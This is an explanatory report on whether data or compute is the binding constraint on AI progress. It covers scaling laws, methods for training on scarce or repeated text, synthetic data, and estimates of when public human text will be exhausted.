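# Data or Compute as the Limit on AI Progress, and How to Forecast a Data-Limited Future

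## What it means for data or compute to limit progress

An AI model acquires its abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well on a large set of examples. Training requires two main inputs, computing power (usually called compute) and data. Developers have increased both enormously since 2020, and their models have become far more capable. Researchers disagree about which of the two now limits progress. The dispute matters for forecasting because most AI forecasts extend a trend in compute, and these forecasts could overestimate the pace of progress if data runs out first.

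### How developers train a language model

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This stage gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and carry out tasks.

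The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both stages. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained a separate specialist for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent work, where a model acts through software tools. Each specialist began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good worked examples. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Finally, DeepSeek trained one model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

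In the dispute over bottlenecks, "data" includes the graded tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning, as well as text. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them, describe the usual arrangement. A reinforcement learning environment determines which actions the model can take and what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is usually automatic. In one common design, the environment holds a software project with some failing tests, the task is to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, the model works in a clone of Excel and must build a pivot table from raw figures, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

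### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another four. If the model trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text are counted twice. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those.

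DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token, so its pretraining compute was about 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the figure about 33-fold. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifty times as much. The rule is approximate because it leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, as the derivation in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. These operations become significant when the training passages are long.

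Data is one of the factors in this formula, which is partly why the two sides of the dispute can misunderstand each other. A developer who wants to put ten times as much compute into a training run has to enlarge the model, run more tokens through it, or both. If the supply of new text stops growing, the extra compute has to go into more parameters or more passes over old text. Researchers estimate how much that helps using scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data.

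### Where the compute goes

The final training run that produces a released model takes a small part of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over later periods. Most of the rest is experiment compute, used for trials at various scales to find out which ideas work. Some goes to models that the company never releases, and some to generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. The final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

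Companies also need compute to serve their users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 split between research and serving was roughly even.

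A company can be short of compute for one of these purposes and have enough for another. Anthropic says in the filing that it has operated in a "compute-constrained environment", meaning that customers want more than it can supply. That shortage alone does not show whether a larger training run would have produced a much better model. The uses do compete, though, because Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, and a chip that is serving customers is not available for experiments.

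### Three kinds of data shortage

Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage a developer can face, in quantity, quality and coverage, and credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley.

When the shortage is one of quantity, a developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more coding environments at a difficulty it already has. Where quality is the problem, the data teaches the right skills but demonstrates them poorly. For example, a collection of mathematics answers might lack solutions in which an expert sets out every step. Developers can raise average quality without acquiring new data by filtering out bad pages.

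A dataset has a coverage gap when it lacks some knowledge or skill entirely, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. These gaps can be hard to spot. A developer may have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of how an analyst builds one, and another million finished spreadsheets would not fill that gap.

Token counts measure little about training data besides its quantity. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on 45 trillion tokens has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to those of the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about a third of the parameters. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. But the new model also had a different architecture and was trained on over a third more tokens, so the comparison can't show how much data quality contributed.

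### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise progress most, because the other inputs cannot easily replace it. The definition depends on marginal value, the gain from having a bit more of an input, rather than on which input is scarcest. Suppose a developer has four units of compute and one unit of data, in units chosen so that equal amounts match. The value of an extra unit of either depends on how the two combine.

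| How compute and data combine | Progress now | With compute doubled | With data doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairing (the smaller amount sets progress) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Partial substitution (harmonic mean) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Full substitution (simple average) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Data is the scarcer input in every row. Under strict pairing, data is a complete bottleneck, since more compute achieves nothing. Under full substitution, doubling compute helps more than doubling data, and the scarcity of data hardly matters. The camps mostly disagree about which row is closest to real AI development. A company deciding where to spend will also compare the gain per dollar, since doubling a dataset can cost far more or far less than doubling a cluster of chips.

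Reinforcement learning looks fairly close to strict pairing. A model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails, as Barber and Denain explain. Extra attempts at such a task waste compute, and the developer needs a better set of tasks instead. Pretraining leaves more room for substitution, because a developer short of text can enlarge the model, repeat the text or use a model to generate more.

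Whether data is the bottleneck also depends on the subject. Forethought observes that coding data is abundant, while data that demonstrates good research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) is much scarcer. Programs are also relatively easy to check with tests, and setting up a software project as a training environment costs comparatively little. Someone can reasonably think that data is the bottleneck for pretraining on web text but not for code.

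The limiting input also changes over time. Forethought judges that in 2025 the limited supply of good internet text made progress slower than it would have been with more text, but that new gains from reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. A bottleneck in this sense can therefore coexist with rapid progress. Reinforcement learning then created a need for environments and tasks. By May 2026, a shortage of computing capacity had also become apparent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview lists an analysis in which demand for tokens from deployed models appears to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply them.

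A single model can face different limits for different goals. DeepSeek says that post-training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash involved no algorithmic innovation and that every substantive change was in the data pipeline, where it automated how examples and environments were made. In the same report, DeepSeek identifies compute, storage and bandwidth as the main obstacle to making the model cheaper to run.

### Why forecasters chose compute, and what effective compute adds

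Compute became the standard driving trend because outsiders can measure it and because it has grown steadily. When a developer publishes a model's size and token count, the formula above gives the training compute. Otherwise, an analyst can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the time they were doing useful work. Epoch AI treats its well-documented estimates as accurate to within a factor of three. That error is small compared with the growth in compute for frontier language models, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at 5 times a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. No comparable measure exists for the quality or coverage of data.

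The trend is less regular from one model to the next. OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. Epoch AI thought a return to the trend was likely, "though perhaps not for long". The computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still take a larger share.

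Raw compute doesn't measure how efficiently developers use each operation, and they keep finding ways to get more out of it. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the resulting efficiency gain. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a capability that used to take 3 × 10^24, the gain is threefold, and a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses the method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which may be wrong because some methods seem to help large runs more than small ones.

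Nobody knows the rate of software progress well. Epoch AI's overview gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, the central guess implies that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and the ends of the interval imply 10-fold and 250-fold. Software progress can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in a compute-based forecast. "Software" here includes better data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. A forecaster who extends a trend in effective compute therefore assumes, often without saying so, that data will keep improving at the old rate.

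### The main positions

Those who think compute is the limit argue that more compute has been the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress so far to growth in compute and adds that sustaining the recent rate of growth takes exponentially increasing capital. Those who think data is the limit argue that progress depends chiefly on better data and that good data is running short. Beren Millidge supports the first of these claims in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that much of what researchers credit to algorithms came from data. A related view, which Barber and Denain's interviews support, is that good tasks accumulate slowly because managing experts and checking their work is hard, even though finding experts is fairly easy. Forethought argues that the limit is temporary, because AI systems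 that do AI research would find ways to learn from far less data.

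## How far extra compute can make up for missing data

The most careful measurements of how well compute can replace data come from pretraining. Researchers can hold the amount of text constant, vary the model and the length of training, and measure how well the trained model predicts unseen text. The starting point is a formula fitted when text was plentiful. Later experiments deliberately limited the text, and their results changed researchers' understanding of the tradeoff in several ways.

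### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss L measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data.

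Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original constants matched the points poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that this happened because their fitting procedure averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
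|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a (exponent on parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b (exponent on data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The correction matters most for the data term. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings. The corrected constants imply about 20 but are still uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value.

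### Why model size and data grow together

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of a × A/N^a. Raising D by 1% costs the same extra compute and lowers the loss by about 1% of b × B/D^b. If one of these gains is larger, the developer should move compute towards it. At the best split they are equal:

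a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Substituting D = C/6N, where C is the compute budget, gives the best model size and dataset for any budget:

N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and D grows as C^(a/(a+b))

With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so the optimal model size and amount of training data both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With a hundred times as much compute, the optimal model is about ten times larger and trains on about ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models since 2020, compute-optimal training needs about 2.2 times as much data each year.

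Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### Larger models on a fixed stock of text

If D stops growing and the developer uses all further compute to add parameters, A/N^a shrinks towards zero but B/D^b stays constant. The loss therefore cannot fall below E + B/D^b.

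Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. With that much text, the corrected constants give a data term of 2,085 / (3 × 10^14)^0.3658, or about 0.011, so the floor is about 1.828. The original constants would give a data term of 0.031, nearly three times as large.

The compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has about 22 trillion parameters. Its loss is 0.0217 above E, and the model term and the data term each contribute about half of that gap. Enlarging the model can remove only the model term's half. In the table below, the last column gives the increase in compute that would achieve the same loss if text were unlimited.

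| Parameters | Compute used | Loss above E | Equivalent increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion | 1× | 0.0217 | 1× |
| 220 trillion | 10× | 0.0155 | 6× |
| 2,200 trillion | 100× | 0.0128 | 19× |
| 22,000 trillion | 1,000× | 0.0116 | 34× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.0106 | 56× |

Villalobos and colleagues made this calculation with the same constants and concluded that training larger models on fixed data could match at most about two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They estimated that progress could continue this way, though more and more slowly, for another three to six years before reaching a plateau.

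The ceiling of 56 does not depend on the amount of text available. Under the formula, it equals (1 + b/a)^((a+b)/ab), which contains no D. A developer with more text can reach a lower loss before running out, but the maximum further gain from adding parameters alone is the same factor. The original constants give a ceiling of 51, so the correction barely affects this result.

The extrapolation is less reliable, because a dataset of 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the largest one used to fit the formula, and the models in the lower rows of the table would have far less than one token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit because the losses were oddly high, in some cases 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. If very large models behaved the same way on scarce text, the true gain would be smaller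 than the one in the table.

### Repeating the text

The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token once. A developer short of text can instead train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They trained one model of the largest size on 178 billion fresh tokens and another on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

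From these runs they derived a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect as the repeated text:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times as much unique text, sixteen passes to about 10.5 times, and unlimited passes to 16 times. The result gave developers a rule of thumb that up to four passes are nearly as good as new data. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their figure of 300 trillion tokens, so adding its benefit to that figure would count it twice.

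With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data as the one-pass optimum, and about 7,000 times as much compute. They also found that Python code could partly make up for missing text. Mixing it into the training data had the same effect as having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

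Later work casts doubt on the single constant R*. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added repeated or paraphrased text. It kept the form of the scaling law but replaced D with D + ηD', where D' is the number of added tokens and η is the value of an added token relative to a fresh one.

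They found that η falls as the model grows and as the amount of original text per parameter rises. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that repetition is worth at most about 19 extra datasets for the 14-million-parameter model and about 4 for the 600-million-parameter one. Extending the trend to 70 billion parameters gives roughly 0.6. Based on the same extrapolation, Qin and colleagues recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models.

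The extrapolation may be too pessimistic, though it would be bad news for developers of frontier models if it held. For Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter comparison, the newer study's constants predict a penalty of about 2%, four times what Muennighoff and colleagues measured. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. When Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, they were typically off by about 8%, which is larger than many of the effects at issue.

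### Training methods that need less text

Repetition eventually fails because the model overfits, memorising details of its training text that do not help it with new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far better methods could delay this with unlimited compute. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard training methods, too many passes over the data made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

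Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value. With this stronger weight decay, larger models were consistently better, and the fitted trend levelled off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. If the developer tunes training for scarce data, then, runs at 0.14 tokens per parameter need not go wrong the way the five excluded runs did.

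The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random values, train separately and average their predictions. Each model tends to pick up different useful patterns from the same text. Kim and colleagues estimate, by extrapolation, that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match a single well-tuned model of that size.

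Training that ensemble took a lot of compute. If each of its five members made sixteen passes, as the team's tuning rule implies, together they took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP needed for one compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. Running the finished ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but the team could avoid most of that by training one 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text that an ensemble of eight had written. This single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

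They also tested the methods by further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison overstates how much compute replaced data, because the team had improved the training settings for its own models but not for the standard run. Smaller batches alone, with no extra passes over the data, had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

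Other researchers tried changing what the model learns to predict. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, so it predicts each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones, so each pass over a text gives it different tokens to predict. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models make better use of repeated text and overtake autoregressive ones once compute passes a threshold.

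Later comparisons traced most of this advantage to hiding tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that autoregressive models did as well or better when training included weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of weight decay on models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The reported loss for a diffusion model is only an upper bound, so the final difference does not show which model is better.

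Masking tokens still helped a little when weight decay was strong. Xu and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on both clean and partly masked copies of its text, which takes two forward passes per batch. At 200 million to 400 million tokens, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

By 2026 this line of work had its own benchmark, Slowrun, which fixes the data at 100 million tokens of web text and leaves compute essentially unlimited (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) changed the network itself. It found that standard models trained on 10 million to 100 million words often got worse beyond a certain size. Models that run the same layers repeatedly use more compute without adding parameters that could memorise the text, and they learned more from the data at both ends of that range.

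Other methods reduce the amount of compute needed instead. In sparse training, most of the possible connections in the network stay switched off. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models trained on repeated data matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer operations. That reduction matters when the alternative requires thousands of times the normal compute, but the experiments used datasets of only around a billion tokens.

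The scarce-data experiments also exposed a flaw in the scaling law. Because its terms simply add, the formula implies that halving the data costs a small model and a large model exactly the same amount of loss. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text and found that the cost grew with the size of the model. They proposed a law in which the two terms interact:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

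U is the amount of unique text, and r sets how abruptly the limiting factor changes from model size to data. When both laws were fitted to the smaller datasets and used to predict the results for 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for the old one.

Under the new law, the amount of data also sets a floor on loss, but nobody yet knows where that floor lies for frontier-scale datasets. Extrapolated to 300 trillion tokens, the fitted curve gives a floor of about 0.77, while the older formula gives 1.83. Losses on different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the gap is this wide mainly because a fit to 400 million tokens is a poor guide to a dataset nearly a million times larger.

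### Training on text that models write

The most common way to produce synthetic pretraining data is rephrasing, in which a generator model rewrites existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, explains that a small generator is enough because the source page supplies the content. It reports that several developers have put substantial compute into rephrased text, but that researchers still have a poor understanding of when the method works.

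*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of models trained on web text alone, synthetic text alone, and mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. The synthetic text was either rephrased web pages or new textbook-style passages. The main result, as Qin and colleagues summarise it, was that training was 5 to 10 times faster with about 30% rephrased text in the mixture. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so much of the gain probably came from higher quality, and a developer who already filters carefully might gain less.

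Several parts of the recipe could matter. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the instructions to the generator, the generator itself, the source pages and the natural text in the mixture. For each combination, the researchers trained a new model on 21 billion tokens. The best combination produced a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, so the supply of rephrased text can be very large.

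A large supply of rewritten text is useful only if the later versions still improve the model. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests this directly by rewriting every document in a fixed collection many times as an encyclopaedia article, mixing the versions with the originals, and training a 300-million-parameter model with no limit on compute. Qin and colleagues ran a similar comparison across model sizes, with up to 16 paraphrases per document. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. They extrapolate that paraphrasing would be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards.

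Taken at face value, that extrapolation is hard to reconcile with developers' continued investment in rephrasing. One possible explanation is that the paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose output may be of little use for training a much larger one. Another is that developers use rephrasing mainly to improve poor pages, while Qin and colleagues used it to get more training data from text that was already well curated.

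Such tests may also overstate the benefit of synthetic data. The 1.7-billion-parameter generator had been trained on far more text than the small collections it was paraphrasing, so its paraphrases could add knowledge those collections lacked. A frontier developer that has used up the world's text has no generator trained on more text than its own model. Qin and colleagues also left the compute used to write the paraphrases out of their totals.

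Training on model output can also do harm. Villalobos and colleagues review experiments in which each new model was trained on the previous model's output, and the text became steadily more uniform and less realistic. A model tends to under-produce rare material, so the next model has less of it to learn from and produces even less, and after several rounds much of the variety in the original human text is gone.

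Kim and colleagues showed that this decline is avoidable. They had a 300-million-parameter model write text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without synthetic text, but it was essential to keep the original text in the mixture.

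A student can outdo its teacher even though both draw on the same text. A likely explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that the student behaves like a small ensemble. It learns the patterns the teacher found and, because it starts from different random values, also finds some of its own in the original text. The synthetic text adds no facts about the world, but it helps the student learn more from the original.

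In some fields, a developer can add information by checking a model's output. A proof checker or a set of software tests can reject wrong answers, which makes the remaining answers more reliable than the model's unfiltered output. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. They are less sure whether the approach extends to ordinary writing, where no program can tell a good paragraph from a bad one.

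### What this implies for substitution

These results fit partial substitution best of the three ways compute and data might combine. Extra compute kept lowering the loss after the amount of text stopped growing, so strict pairing is too pessimistic for pretraining. But full substitution is also wrong, because each further increase in compute lowered the loss by less, and the amount of text limited how far it could fall.

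Extra compute is an inefficient substitute for data. At fivefold growth a year, a frontier developer would need almost six years to increase its compute 10,000-fold, which is about the increase that Kim and colleagues used for their best ensemble. Over those years, compute-optimal scaling would require 100 times as much data, but the ensemble methods were equivalent to having only about 4 to 5 times as much. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would cover about two years of growth in the demand for data, and after that the developer would need another gain of the same size.

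It is unclear whether even the fivefold gain would hold at the frontier. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. Their fitted curves suggest that the factor stays about the same at larger scales, but Qin and colleagues found that repeated text helps less as models grow. Part of that decline might come from training settings, since Qin and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 1.6, while Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 was best for their largest models on very scarce text. An experiment at 10 billion parameters or more, with weight decay retuned, would help settle the question.

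Nearly all of these studies also score a model by how well it predicts more text of the kind it trained on. They therefore measure how well compute makes up for having too little data and, in the rephrasing work, for having low-quality data. They offer little evidence that compute can make up for kinds of data missing from the training set.

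## Estimates of how much text exists and when it runs out

Developers need substitutes for fresh text only once they have used most of what exists. Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known estimate of when that will happen. They estimate the usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets keep growing, they expect developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

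### How Villalobos and colleagues counted the text

They began by estimating the size of Google's index of the web. They measured how often each of 100 words appears in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one sampled page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from individual words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

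An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Combined with the central estimate of the number of pages, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Filtering this raw total for quality leaves 10% to 40% of the text, and training on the remainder several times makes it equivalent to 2 to 5 times as much text. The geometric mean of each range (20% and about 3.2) gives a usable stock of 510 × 0.2 × 3.2, or about 330 trillion tokens. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore represents about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

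New writing adds to the stock slowly. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear upward trend, even though the number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year. One possible reason is that old pages disappear, as most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of the size of future training sets. One extends the historical growth in training sets, about 2.5-fold a year according to *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster* (O'Brien, 2024). The other starts from growth in training compute, about fourfold a year at the time, and assumes the compute-optimal split, under which data doubles each year. The combined projection reaches the stock of available text in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

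They also expressed the limit in compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a training run on D tokens uses a model with D/20 parameters, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 400 trillion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected the largest training run to reach in 2028. For 300 trillion, it gives 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Because demand grows exponentially, large errors in the estimated stock of text shift the date it runs out by only a few years. If training sets double every year, a stock ten times larger lasts just 3.3 years longer. The date is more sensitive to how developers train their models. Many overtrain, which means using a smaller model and more text than the compute-optimal split, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027 and hundredfold overtraining by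 2025. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about tenfold.

They modelled a company choosing how much to overtrain to maximise profit from a fixed compute budget, where customers buy more when the model is better or cheaper. The most profitable policy ranged from no overtraining to overtraining by a factor of about 100, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price.

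### Why the 2022 date was too early

In the first version of the study, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024. They estimated the stock of such text at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. To get this figure, they added up digitised books, scientific papers and public code, then assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in the training sets of the time.

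The estimated stock of usable text rose about fivefold when other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments on repeating data then raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these findings moved the median date for running out of text to 2028.

Later training sets show that the revision was right. The 2022 estimate of nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, well above the top of the 2022 range. The forecast failed because the researchers had identified good text by its source, and developers found ways to select it from ordinary web pages. Another upward revision is possible but could not be as large. The 2024 estimate counts 10% to 40% of the indexed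 web as usable, so using every page would raise it by a factor of 2.5 to 10, enough for one to three more years if training sets double annually.

### Why sparse models use more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a forecasting essay, argues that these models need less compute but far more text to reach a given loss.

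Nesov combines two measurements to estimate that the optimal amount of training data is about 240 tokens per active parameter (6 × 40) for a model with one in 32 parameters active. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was optimal for its dense model Llama 3 405B, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A January 2025 study of sparse models found that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter was about three times the dense figure when one in eight parameters were active, and about six times when one in 32 were.

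If a model is trained with C FLOP of compute on r tokens per active parameter, its training set has √(r × C/6) tokens. At 240 tokens per parameter, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Nesov thought possible in 2026, would use 400 trillion tokens. That is more than all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use 1,400 trillion, 3.5 times what Villalobos and colleagues assumed for a run of the same size.

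Developers often train at even higher ratios. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the training details of 257 models. The median mixture-of-experts model had 1,640 training tokens per active parameter, and the median dense model with 10 billion to 100 billion parameters had 210. The next table applies several ratios to Nesov's run and to the stock of 300 trillion tokens.

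| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Compute that would use 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense optimum) | 115 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100 (fivefold overtraining) | 258 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 240 (Nesov) | 400 trillion | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 670 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 670 trillion | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,640 (median sparse model) | 1,050 trillion | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

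The compute at which text runs out varies about 80-fold between the top and bottom rows, or about 2.7 years at fivefold annual growth in compute. Using Nesov's ratio instead of the dense optimum makes text run out about a year and a half earlier.

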